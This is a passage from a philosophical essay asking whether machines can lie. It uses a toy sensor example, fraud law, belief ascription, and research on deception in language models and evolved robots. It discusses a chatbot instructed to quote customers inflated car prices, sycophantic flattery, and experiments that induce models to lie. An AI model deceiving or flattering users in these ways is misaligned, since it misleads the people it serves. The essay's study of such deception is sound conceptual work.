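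The tank case differs from the firefly case. When S sends HOT from a cold tank, R's probability for cold falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Although R has allowed perfectly for S's habits, the message has moved it further from the truth on that occasion. Readers of the essay made similar points in the comments. In one example, 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. Someone who says "I'm good" raises the probability that he is good from 0.49 to about 0.96. If he is one of the liars, his lie has worked, even though everyone knew how many liars there were. The statement also raises the probability that he is an evil liar, from 0.02 to about 0.04, so whether the hearer has moved towards the truth depends on how finely one divides the possibilities.

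Another comment shows why the probability of the true state is the wrong thing to measure. A seeker wants an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west, and asks a witness who knows where it is. Two witnesses in three want to help, and the rest want to hinder. The object is in the north, and a hindering witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks south, away from the object.

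These replies establish that a signal can mislead a receiver that has taken the sender's habits into account, but not that the signal can be a lie. The broken sensor's HOT misleads R in the same way, and S lied only if the signal had some content that S believed was false. One commenter observes that nobody can equate a signal's meaning with what it makes probable and still define lying sensibly. Calling the 2 per cent "liars" already assumes that the word "good" means something apart from the statistics of its use.

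According to the essay, Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett recover that content by taking a signal's meaning only from situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. Under the learned rule, S earned a reward whenever R opened the cooling valve. An open valve suits both machines when the tank is hot, but only S when it is cold. S sends HOT when the tank is hot, so HOT means that the tank is hot, and S states something false when it sends HOT while the tank is cold. This explains why lying depends on a background of honest signals, and why S's messages lose their meaning if its interests never coincide with R's.

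The solution works less well for the programmer's rule, because a sensor with a fixed rule has no rewards. Suppose the programmer has also made S send COLD when its record is HOT. Its messages would then be the same as those of a sensor that uses the opposite code. A receiver that learned from experience would soon treat HOT as the signal for cold and do very well. But R does not learn. It opens the valve whenever HOT arrives because its designers built it for the ordinary code, and that code makes the message false. So the protocol is the better guide to content for machines with a designed code, and the common-interest account is most useful where there is no protocol.

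### The sender vouches for it

A signal can have a meaning without being a statement. Someone who sends HOT to test the wire, for example, has not vouched for anything. *Lying, Liars and Language* (Simpson, 1992) treats this vouching as what is special about lying. A liar openly presents himself as believing something and asks the hearer to trust that presentation. He therefore intends to deceive the hearer about three things: the matter itself, what he believes, and his sincerity in presenting that belief.

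A sensor is unlikely to meet all those conditions. But other accounts of assertion require only that the speaker take responsibility for what it says. Marsili holds that a group asserts a claim only if it explicitly presents the claim as true and thereby commits itself to the claim's truth. In one of Marsili's examples, a company knows that its e-cigarette batteries can explode and advertises only that the smoke is safe. The company has misled its customers but has not lied, because it never committed itself to the claim that the device is safe.

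Commitments of this kind suit machines better than invitations to trust. *Empty Commitments* (2026), which applies the idea to agents built on language models, recounts how research on software agents first treated commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions and later as a social relation between agents. Such a relation can be recorded. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise* (2026), agents in a simulated workplace keep a ledger of their promises, which they can use to work out who may release each one. R could keep a similar ledger of S's reports, recording each HOT, checking it later against the tank, and no longer acting on S's messages after too many errors. Sending HOT would then put S's standing with R at risk, while sending a signal marked as a test would not. This is a thin sort of commitment, but observers can check it without knowing what S believes, which Singh complained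 they could not do under FIPA.

Commitment by itself does not separate lies from mistakes, since the broken sensor fails to meet its commitment just as the learned rule does. A sender can also make a commitment it is in no position to honour. *The Polite Liar* (2025) considers a language model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar, and treats this as an assertion that claims knowledge the model lacks.

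Almotahari argues that present language models do not assert anything. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when they give their word, which in turn requires the ability to cooperate in conversation. Cooperating requires respect for the other person's purposes in the exchange. Anyone who shows such respect is owed respect in return, and since nobody owes it to a language model, the model cannot be showing it. Defenders of machine assertion might say instead that models "quasi-assert", conveying information in the same way but without beliefs or intentions. Almotahari replies that quasi-assertion either depends on cooperation, in which case models cannot do it, or is a different way of passing on knowledge.

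The weak point is the assumption that only the human way of asserting counts. Almotahari acknowledges that this use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology, and suggests that language models may pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does, by indicating something rather than telling anyone. That description fits an ordinary thermometer, which has no separate record for its reading to contradict. It fits S less well, because S keeps a record apart from its message, and the two can differ.

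If commitment needs a person who can answer for it, the obvious candidate is the owner. Companies make assertions through spokespersons, and Marsili allows a spokesperson to improvise within the authority the company has given. Herzfeld (2023), in *Is Your Computer Lying*, similarly advises anyone deceived by a computer to look for the hidden agent who benefits. Looking for a person behind the machine works well for the programmer's rule, where the programmer can be the liar and S the mouthpiece. With the learned rule, the elements of the lie are divided between the owner, who is answerable for the message but did not know that the tank was cold, and S, which had the record of a cold tank but is answerable for nothing. We can say that S itself lied only if we accept the thin commitment that R's ledger provides.

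### Whether a machine can be lied to

Simpson sets a high standard for the addressee too, since a liar must assume that the hearer has the concept of belief and can form beliefs about the liar's beliefs. Simpson also cites research suggesting that children's awareness of other people's intentions may not fully develop until they are 10 or 12. But people do lie to seven-year-olds, so the standard must be lower than full awareness, though it is not obvious how much lower.

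English law traditionally understood deceiving as inducing a person to believe something false, which seemed to exclude machines. According to a case note on *Davies v Flackett* (1973), nobody can deceive a machine, because it has no mind, although the position might differ under the Theft Acts. The article *The Fraud Act 2006* applies the same reasoning to a ticket machine at a railway station. The government also accepted this reasoning. In a statement recorded in Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, a minister said that the offence of obtaining services by deception did not cover people who gave false details to get paid data from the internet, because a machine "has no mind".

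The same requirement caused difficulties with human victims. The article on the Fraud Act, by a defence lawyer, describes how lawyers would cross-examine a merchant who had accepted a payment card, to show that he hadn't thought about what the customer was representing. If he hadn't, the misrepresentation had not influenced his mind, and he had arguably not been deceived, any more than a ticket machine could be.

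The law commissioners had already taken up the problem in a 1999 consultation. According to the Law Commission's *Fraud and Deception*, their final report recommended replacing eight deception offences with two new ones, fraud and obtaining services dishonestly. Parliament partly adopted the recommendations in the Fraud Act 2006. Section 11 of the Act makes it an offence to obtain services by a dishonest act, whether or not anyone is deceived. Section 2 covers false representations, and under section 2(5) a representation may count as made if someone submits it, in any form, to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention.

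Section 2(5) does not imply that machines have minds or can be deceived. The offence under section 2 depends on the sender rather than the victim. The sender must act dishonestly and know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading. Like a lie, the offence does not have to succeed. But the sender must intend a gain or a loss, and need not intend anyone to believe anything. The section concerns persons who make representations to machines, and does not make S capable of making a representation of its own.

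A definition of lying must require more than a device that responds. If HOT does nothing in R except close a circuit and open the valve, sending it falsely is much like using a stolen key. If R instead stores "tank hot" and uses that value to run the valve, sound an alarm and schedule maintenance, a false HOT changes the information R works from. In a third case, R first stores "S reports hot" and copies the claim into its own record only when S's past reports have been good. R then has a state about S's claim as well as a state about the tank. This is at least the outline of what Simpson requires, and FIPA's receivers need something like it to infer what a sender believes.

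The ignored report fails even the lowest of these standards, because R neither stores it nor acts on it, and S puts nothing at risk by sending it. S has therefore not told R anything, though HOT may still have its dictionary meaning in that system. For Simpson, a lie without uptake is only an intended lie. Sakama and colleagues, however, assume that a hearer recognises a message as soon as the speaker sends it, so on their account S might still have communicated with R.

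## What a machine believes

S's message to R that the tank is hot is a lie only if S believes that the tank is not hot. According to Castro, Morris held that a computer believes whatever it asserts because it obeys its program. If Morris is right, S could never lie.

Obedience to a program explains why S sends HOT, but the argument doesn't show that anything in S agrees with HOT. Under the programmer's rule, S obeys its program both when it stores COLD and when it sends HOT. A clerk can likewise follow his instructions exactly while writing down figures he thinks are false. To meet the untruthfulness condition, a machine needs something besides the message that the message can contradict.

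### The record and its label

The simplest candidate for what S believes is its record, which guides S's actions other than sending the message, such as how often it takes readings. In the broken sensor case, S stores HOT, takes a reading every second and sends HOT, so it believes its report but is mistaken. Under the programmer's rule, S stores COLD, takes a reading every minute and sends HOT, so its message contradicts its record. In the accidental truth case, S stores HOT and sends COLD, so its message is also untruthful, even though the tank happens to be cold.

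In the guess, S has no record that the message contradicts, so the guess fails the usual condition. It does meet Carson's weaker condition, which requires only that the speaker not believe the statement. That condition is too weak for machines, because a doorbell believes nothing and would meet it every time it rang.

The words "apart from sending its message" are essential. If sending the message were one of the actions that a record guides, whatever state produced the message HOT would count as a belief that the tank is hot, and Morris would be right.

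The record must also be identified by what it does, whatever its label. Suppose S follows the programmer's rule and has two memory cells, and someone swaps their labels.

| Cell | What fills it | What it controls | Contents | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probe | How often S takes readings | COLD | Tank temperature | Last message |
| 2 | A copy of each outgoing message | Nothing | HOT | Last message | Tank temperature |

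An engineer who relies on the labels will conclude at first that S believes the tank is cold, and later that S believes it is hot. The same message therefore changes from untruthful to sincere, even though S's wiring and rules have not changed and it still takes one reading a minute and sends HOT. An engineer who relies on the roles will pick cell 1 both times, because the probe fills that cell and the timing of the readings depends on it.

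The symbols in the cell are labels as well. A manufacturer could swap COLD and HOT in every rule that writes to cell 1 or reads from it. The new unit would behave exactly like the old one, but it would store HOT whenever the tank was cold, and that HOT would be its belief that the tank is cold. If this unit sent accurate messages, the linked version of Castro's test would find the wrong symbol in the first square and mistakenly return the verdict "lie".

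One drawback of identifying a record by its role is that roles can conflict. Suppose cell 2 also controls a warning lamp. S would then time its readings as if the tank were cold and light its lamp as if the tank were hot, and nothing in the wiring would make one cell the real record. One could say that S has no belief about the tank, or that it has a belief only relative to some of its actions. Either answer is defensible, but anyone writing a definition has to choose one.

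### Beliefs that explain behaviour

An engineer who cannot inspect the inside of machine S might still have reason to say what it believes. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

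McCarthy's example is a thermostat that can believe the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. Its one goal is for the room to be OK. It has no opinion about the weather and doesn't believe that it believes anything. If someone cuts its wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say that it knows the room is too cold, because saying so might help whoever comes to repair it. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, he asked whether one of the thermostats had a false belief, but none did; the cause was a stuck valve. The broken sensor is the opposite kind of fault, because its record is false and needs correcting.

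McCarthy proposed several rules for choosing which beliefs to ascribe to a machine. Beliefs should come from observation, communication or other beliefs, and should change in a reasonable way. They should be as consistent as possible. Together with the machine's goals, they should account for its behaviour, and we should ascribe no more of them than we need. We should also count a machine's assertions among its beliefs unless we ascribe to it a goal or subgoal that involves lying.

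That turns Morris's view into a default that evidence can overturn. Under the programmer's rule, the default is that S believes the tank is hot. But S reads hot tanks every second and is reading this one every minute, so it makes more sense to say that S believes the tank is cold and has some goal that the false message serves. When S guesses, the default would give it a belief that changes at random, so it is better to ascribe no belief.

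The drawback is that untruthfulness now depends on goals. Anyone who doubts that S has goals must use the default, under which S is sincere.

Different combinations of belief and goal can also explain the same behaviour. Perhaps S believes the tank is hot and wants to check hot tanks once a minute. McCarthy doubted that radically different ascriptions would be equally good for any system of practical interest. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions unless the text is very short. S has only two signals and two reading rates, so it is like a very short text, and more than one ascription may fit it. The belief an observer ascribes to S also depends on what the observer sees. In the case of the accidental truth, someone who compares only the tank and the message will take S to believe that the tank is cold, while someone who also times the readings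 will take S to believe that it is hot.

Explanations of this kind are more convincing when the machine does more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* he applies the term to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. Dennett (1996) argues that Kasparov could see the purposes of its attack afterwards. He explains the win by Deep Blue's sensitivity to those purposes, and another explanation as short would be hard to find.

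### A state that represents the tank

Two machines could behave alike for different reasons, so some philosophers want a belief to be an identifiable state inside the machine. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a symbol or a pattern of activity, from its content, which is what it represents. In S, the vehicle is the value stored in cell 1, and the content is presumably that the tank is cold.

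The record might instead represent the current coming from the probe, since it corresponds to that too. If so, the broken sensor's record is true, because the current is high. But S would then have no beliefs about the tank in any of the nine cases, and so could not contradict them. To say that the broken sensor has a false belief about the tank, one needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Williams and colleagues mention several possibilities, including the state's relations to inputs, behaviour, training examples and other representations.

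A machine can have different attitudes to the same content, so knowing the content of a stored state is also not enough to show what the machine believes. As Williams and colleagues point out, believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. Likewise, a stored HOT might be a target, meaning that the tank should become hot. If S stored HOT as a target and sent COLD, the mismatch would not be evidence of a lie.

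The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein count a machine's state as a belief only if the machine uses it to produce suitable behaviour. For language models, they also require that the states be accurate where the model is competent, consistent with one another, and similar in form across subjects. S's record meets the last two requirements only because S has a single subject and a single stored value. A state can meet the requirements to varying degrees. If belief comes in degrees, so does untruthfulness, and a definition that returns only "lie" or "no lie" needs a threshold.

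### Belief without a mind

Most of these requirements come from human belief, and one response is to ask for less. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, defines "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which require neither consciousness nor a mind. Let *B*(*p*) be a state directed at the proposition *p*, and *D*(*q*) a state directed at *q*. They are a g-belief and a g-desire if they meet two conditions:

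1. *B*(*p*) and *D*(*q*) together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
2. The machine can combine such states flexibly. It could have a different belief with the same desire, or a different desire with the same belief, and each change would function to produce different behaviour.

A state's function here depends on its history. It has a function if designers put it there for its effects, or if training or selection kept it because those effects were useful. A state can fail to perform its function, so a g-belief can be false. A table might meet the first condition, since its four legs have the function of letting people sit at it, but it fails the second because it cannot remove a leg in response to anything. A thermostat with an adjustable target meets both. An animal's warning call fails the second if it always triggers flight, because the call then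 means both "there is a predator" and "run".

Under a strict reading of this definition, S has no g-beliefs. A record of COLD always produces one reading a minute, and S has no separate state that could combine with the record to produce anything else. Suppose the engineers add a switch with two settings, one for watching hot tanks closely and one for watching cold tanks closely. On the second setting, a record of COLD produces a reading every second. S now meets both conditions, and its messages conflict with its g-beliefs in exactly the cases where they conflict with its record. It seems odd that S's untruthfulness should depend on a switch that might never be used. Thormann could reply that, without the switch, the record is like the warning call, and no part of it purely describes the tank.

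For the four cases that bear most directly on untruthfulness, the candidates give S these beliefs about the tank:

| Candidate | Broken sensor, sends HOT | Programmer's rule, sends HOT | Guess, sends HOT | Accidental truth, sends COLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Hot | Cold | None | Hot |
| Best explanation of behaviour | Hot | Cold, if S has a goal that involves lying | None | Hot, if the observer times the readings |
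| Internal representation | Hot, if the state is about the tank | Cold, on the same assumption | None | Hot, on the same assumption |
| G-belief | Hot, with the switch | Cold, with the switch | None | Hot, with the switch |

All four can separate a lie from an honest mistake, which definitions based only on outward behaviour struggle to do. In one of Thormann's examples, a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, which is false. It tells a user that the emoji exists and convinces her with a link to a forum. Because the answer misleads her and may serve a goal of pleasing users, it counts as deceptive under some behavioural definitions. But the answer agrees with what the model represents as true, so it is an honest mistake, like a false reading from a broken sensor.

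A false belief can also be useful. Thormann suggests that a model trained to satisfy users might acquire the false g-belief that every user's idea is brilliant, because that belief leads to successful behaviour. Its flattery would then be sincere. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a definition of lying to cover flattery, although people who flatter sincerely are not lying either.

For a machine like S, the record identified by its role seems the best choice. It gives the expected answers without a switch or any assumption about goals. This choice still requires assuming that the stored value is about the tank, which is reasonable given S's design.

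### Whether only the programmer believes anything

A sceptic can accept everything said about S's record and still deny that it is a belief. On this view, the memory cell is like a note in a filing cabinet, and only the person who designed the filing system believes anything.

One difficulty is that the programmer may know nothing about the tank. She wrote the rule months ago and may since have forgotten it or died, while S still uses a record of COLD to time its readings. At most, she had the general belief, when she wrote the rule, that any HOT sent from a record of COLD would be false. Dennett makes a similar point about Deep Blue's principal designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. Hsu did not find the winning moves, and he would never have dared to take a pawn while his king was under attack, as the machine once did. Any explanation of that move has to mention information that Deep Blue had and Hsu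 lacked. Dennett does not think that this makes Deep Blue morally responsible, so one can credit a machine with beliefs without blaming it for anything.

Courts have had to decide whose knowledge counts when machines deal with machines. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2, a trading firm, traded through a program written by a Mr Boonen. The program offered to sell Ether at about 10 bitcoin each whenever the exchange's list of orders was empty or abnormally thin. On 19 April 2017, faults in Quoine's systems caused the exchange to close some customers' positions and place orders to buy Ether for them at the best available price. The two sides' programs made seven trades at B2C2's prices. According to the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), no human knew of the trades until afterwards. Quoine then reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

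Quoine argued in part that the customers had bought under a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew this, or ought to have known. This defence required somebody on B2C2's side to have a state of mind. Quoine asked the judge to imagine the parties meeting on the floor of an exchange, but he refused because they had chosen to trade without any human involvement. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) agreed. It reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer programmed it to do, and always gives the same output for the same input, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's.

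The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a programmer need not foresee the particular mistake, as long as he has a certain kind of mistake in mind and designs the program to exploit it. It was answering critics who objected that nobody can know about a mistake that has not yet happened. The court considers what the person knew at any time from the programming to the contract, so the test also covers someone who learns of the mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it. It found that Mr Boonen neither knew of the customers' mistake nor had reason to. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

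The case concerned knowledge of another party's mistake, rather than disbelief in one's own statement, but its reasoning also applies to the programmer's rule. The programmer need not know today's temperature if she knew that her rule would produce false messages of this kind. The reasoning can even apply to the broken sensor, if an operator discovers the fault and keeps S running to benefit from the false alarms. S would still be sincere, and the operator would be exploiting that. The reasoning helps little with the guess, because someone who programs S to pick at random knows that some messages will be false but doesn't believe that any particular message is.

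How to apply the court's approach is less clear when nobody wrote the rule. The court relied on the program being deterministic. A trained neural network can be deterministic too, but its programmer usually doesn't know what its outputs will be. Under the learned rule, the court's approach would still apply to a developer who saw that the reward would encourage false messages, or to an operator who noticed them and did nothing. If no one foresaw or noticed them, then under this approach no one disbelieved the message, even though S's record contradicts it.

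SCL's *Explainable machine learning* warns that looking to the programmer's knowledge may not be appropriate for decisions made by machine learning. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no human involved at the time. The trial judge left room for a different answer where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". He also quoted Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who expected courts to identify the governing mind of a robot as they already do for a corporation, but neither judge explained how courts would do this.

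### Language models and the characters they play

It is also unclear whether a language model's apparent beliefs are its own. S's record changes when the probe's reading changes, but a model's answers can also change with the wording of a question or with earlier parts of the conversation. Some of these changes are reasonable responses to new information, but Thormann notes that others are hard to reconcile with the model having beliefs at all.

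Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, discuss a model that was asked what made it anxious and replied that public speaking made its heart race and its palms sweat. The model has neither a heart nor palms, so it seems natural to say that it was playing a person. Berger and Dung compare four views of such behaviour:

- On the *parrot* view, a model repeats patterns from its training text, and ascribing beliefs to it is misleading.
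- On the *simulator* view, the characters a model plays have beliefs in the way that Hamlet does, while the model has none.
- On the *persona selection* view, a model learns to represent many characters, and later training favours one of them, the helpful assistant. The model may or may not have beliefs of its own.
- On the *situational* view, a model sometimes plays a character and sometimes acts on its own beliefs.

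Suppose someone instructs a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth. The model has the true values stored in its weights, but it tells a customer that an inflated figure is the car's true value. On the simulator view, the salesman it plays is dishonest, but the model itself believes nothing. A representation of the true value inside the model wouldn't prove that the model has a belief, because it might be part of the model's portrayal of the salesman. Models do seem to represent other people's beliefs. Thormann cites an experiment in which researchers could read from a model's internal activity both what a character in a story believed and whether that belief was true.

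The philosopher David Chalmers suggests that persistence could distinguish playing a character from having the character's beliefs. If a model always behaves as the character would, saying that it is playing a part explains nothing more, and the model has the character's beliefs, at least in the sense that they best explain its behaviour. Berger and Dung consider it an open question how much persistence is enough. Those who look for beliefs in internal mechanisms could still distinguish role-play from belief when the behaviour is identical.

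The relabelling example suggests a partial answer. Calling the stored value "the character's belief" just relabels it. If the same value also leads the chatbot to reject low offers and arrange insurance for the right amount, it serves as a record in that conversation, whatever we call the salesman. The customer is not acting and may lose real money. But the chatbot might drop the character at the next instruction, and the record would last only as long as the chatbot played the character. Anyone who ascribes a belief to a language model should therefore specify the context in which the model has it. Formal logics of lying, including the one Sakama and colleagues use, take an agent's beliefs as given.

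An experiment by Wannan Yang and colleagues, which Thormann describes, shows how Morris's difficulty can recur inside the model. They told language models either to answer honestly or to lie about true and false statements. In models capable of lying, the instruction to lie reversed the pattern in the final stages of processing, so true statements produced activity that false ones normally would. When the researchers replaced this late activity with activity from the honest condition, the models answered honestly. The late state cannot serve as the record because it leads directly to the answer, and the rule excludes the report itself. If that state were the belief, the models would believe their own lies. An earlier state that still separates true statements from false ones is a better candidate if it also guides something other than the answer, but researchers have not yet established that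 it does.

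## Whether a machine means to mislead

Suppose a technician crosses two wires between S's memory and its transmitter, so that S sends HOT whenever its record is COLD. S's message then contradicts its record, and a definition with no intention condition would count it as a lie. People make similar slips when they say "left" and mean "right", and nobody calls them liars. The traditional definition excludes such slips by requiring that the liar intend the addressee to believe the statement.

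### Keeping the condition or dropping it

Philosophers who count bald-faced lies as lies drop the requirement that a liar intend to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sworn witness who testifies falsely at a violent criminal's trial to avoid being killed by the criminal's associates. The witness does not intend the jury, the judge or anyone else to believe him. These philosophers say he is still lying, though some add that a liar must assert the statement or vouch for its truth.

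In case 8, the ignored report, S has a record of COLD and sends HOT, but the designers built both machines to ignore the report. If HOT conveys nothing to R, the case already fails the statement and addressee conditions, but on Sakama and colleagues' account S may still have made an untruthful statement to R. If so, S has lied unless the definition includes the intention condition, which the case fails because neither S nor its designers aimed at any effect on R.

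It seems wrong to call the ignored report a lie, because HOT has no purpose in it. The witness does not want anyone to believe him, but he testifies to stay alive. A definition of lying can therefore drop the requirement that a liar aim at belief and still require that the liar make the false statement for some purpose.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives another reason to keep some requirement of this kind. A device could toss two coins, one to determine whether it announces that it will trade on inside information and the other to determine whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. That looks like a plan to deceive, but the two tosses are independent, and nothing selects the concealment for its effect on the user.

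Some philosophers keep the intention condition but widen it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a crime boss suspects a henchman of being a police informant and tells him, "There are no informants in my organization." The boss wants the henchman to think that the boss believes this, but doesn't expect the henchman to believe it. The wider versions of the definition count this as a lie, although the traditional one doesn't. A machine could be the target of such a lie only if it stored a value for the contents of S's record separately from its own value for the tank.

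### Where the aim could come from

According to *Can a robot lie?* (Kneer, 2020), most scholars think that doing something intentionally involves wanting to bring it about and knowing, or at least believing, that one is doing it. Morris traced the wanting to the programmer's built-in bias. Castro calls this naive, but the mistake can be stated more precisely.

Suppose two programmers each write a rule that makes a sensor send HOT when it has recorded COLD. One wants to wear out the cooling valve so that her company can sell another. The other wants to exercise the valve regularly and has told everyone who reads the messages. The two sensors are identical, including their rules, yet on Morris's account one sensor wants to mislead and the other does not, a difference that lies entirely in the programmers. Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person who reads out a misleading script when a certain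 situation arises. The reading may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script.

An aim that comes from outside can still become the speaker's own. An employee who lies on his employer's orders is lying, because he knows his words are meant to mislead and says them for that reason. To lie, S needs some counterpart to this knowledge and motive.

*Reasoning About Deceit*, by Bridewell and Isaac, proposes an account of deception that engineers could implement. On their account, ordinary speech follows standing norms, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant. A computer could represent these norms as goals ranked by priority and satisfy as many as possible when they conflict. Deception occurs when another goal, called an ulterior motive, ranks above the norms. For example, a used-car salesman who puts selling the car above telling the truth may say that the wheels are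 in great condition. He is lying if he thinks they are in poor condition and bullshitting if he has no idea. If the wheels are fine and he mentions them to draw attention away from the car's other problems, he is paltering.

S could store a list like this with two goals, to get the valve open and to send a message that matches its record. When the tank is hot, sending HOT achieves both. When the tank is cold, no message achieves both, so what S sends depends on their order. If the valve goal comes first, S sends HOT. An engineer could then make S honest by swapping the two goals, so that it sends COLD.

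Bridewell and Isaac treat an intention to deceive as only one kind of ulterior motive, so their account also covers the frightened witness. But it covers more than lies, because a speaker can make a deceptive statement without believing it false. A definition of lying would have to add the untruthfulness condition.

The programmer's rule is just a row in a table and involves no such list. The learned rule may not involve one either, since training can leave S with only a network of numbers. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* describes the link between a model's internal workings and its intentions as a significant open problem. A variable in the network might correspond to an intention, but nobody can assume that one does.

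In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) argues that a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Systems that meet this condition differ in skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. The learned rule meets the condition if R's stored "tank hot" is a belief and an open valve is S's goal. The programmer's rule does not meet it if the goal belongs to the programmer.

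This account describes a capacity, which doesn't settle whether a particular message was a lie. Sophie can lie to Nicole about her homework even on evenings when she tells the truth. Thormann, criticising Dung among others, argues that behavioural definitions can confuse deception with error. To judge a single message, one has to know whether the goal produced it.

### Signals that survive because they mislead

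Selection might substitute for a goal. If a signal exists today because earlier copies misled receivers, then misleading receivers is in some sense its purpose, even if no designer wanted that.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) produced signals of this kind in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They simulated 100 colonies of ten robots over 500 generations and later ran the evolved controllers in real robots. The robots searched for food in an arena that also contained poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could emit blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked being pushed away from it.

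The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether the best individuals or the best colonies supplied the next generation. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times. When the robots were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, the robots in every run tended to emit blue light far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots were still attracted to blue light. These colonies gathered less food than control colonies with disabled lights.

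Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. Early generations of robots flashed at random, but they gathered around the food, so there was more blue light there. Robots that approached blue light therefore found food sooner, and selection favoured them. A robot could then reduce competition at the food by flashing elsewhere. As in the signalling games, the signal could mislead only because it had earlier been informative.

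A later experiment shows that much of this behaviour is concealment. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, found that robots evolved to emit less light, especially near food. The light was most informative about the food's location in generation 16, then became less so, but its information never fell to zero. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by lighting up beside the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near food, while 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. A robot that stays dark beside the food has not lied, because it has stated nothing. Robots could lie only by lighting up elsewhere, and only if blue light means "food here".

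In the 2007 experiment, each robot's controller was a very simple network with ten inputs, three outputs and 30 connections, and the inputs covered only food, poison and the light around the robot. *After 150 years of watching* concludes that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity. It recommends comparing animals and machines by how complex their deception is, or how far it carries over to new contexts.

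Selection explains why the misleading light exists, but no robot emitted it with an aim. The pressure to hide the food weakened when other robots responded less, so the population adjusted to their responses over many generations, though each robot kept the same connections all its life.

### Making the receiver deaf

An engineer can look for the same kind of adjustment in a single machine by changing how the receiver responds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose its actions differently if they had different effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention similarly. An agent intends its action to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from another action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

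In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it, even though he knows he will.

To apply this to S, suppose the tank is cold and S gains 1 if R cools it. R cools with probability 0.9 when it receives HOT, and sending any message reduces S's payoff by 0.1. If S stays silent, the valve stays shut and S's payoff is 0. Misreporting therefore gives S an average payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The engineer can break the link between message and valve either by making R ignore messages and never cool, or by making R cool with probability 0.9 whatever S does.

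| R's behaviour | Value of sending HOT | Value of silence | Better for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to HOT as usual | 0.8 | 0 | HOT |
| Deaf, never cools | −0.1 | 0 | Silence |
| Cools nine times in ten regardless | 0.8 | 0.9 | Silence |

A machine that sends HOT to get the tank cooled will stop sending it in both altered situations, provided it can detect the change. A machine with a fixed rule to send HOT will keep sending it, and will lose 0.1 each time when R is deaf.

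A machine with a fixed rule table can still adapt. S could record the values of its last ten HOT messages and stop sending when their average drops below zero. If R stopped receiving messages, S would send at most ten more before the average reached −0.1 and S stopped. The table would not change, but under it S's next message would depend on what R had done.

Under the programmer's rule, S carries on because its table doesn't use R's response. The programmer would presumably notice that the valve no longer opened and rewrite the rule or give up. S does not adapt without the programmer, so it makes sense to attribute the intention to the programmer. This is a better reason than naivety for rejecting Morris's account of wanting.

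If S learned its rule, whether it meets the intention condition may depend on whether it is still in training when R goes deaf. If it is, HOT stops earning a reward, and further training will presumably make S send it less often. If the engineers ended the training before they installed S, it may behave exactly as it does under the programmer's rule. Like the evolved robots, it would then have a signal whose history explains why it misleads, but no present aim of misleading.

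An honest message can also pass the test. For example, an honest sensor might save power by not reporting to a controller that can't receive its messages. The test shows only that S sends a message for its effect on R. To be a lie, the message must also contradict what S believes.

The penalty for sending a message also matters. Without it, HOT and silence would both be worth 0 to S once R was deaf, so S might keep sending HOT even though its only reason for sending it had been to open the valve. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals, but only for an agent that always chooses the best policy and keeps its original policy only when that is strictly better than the alternative.

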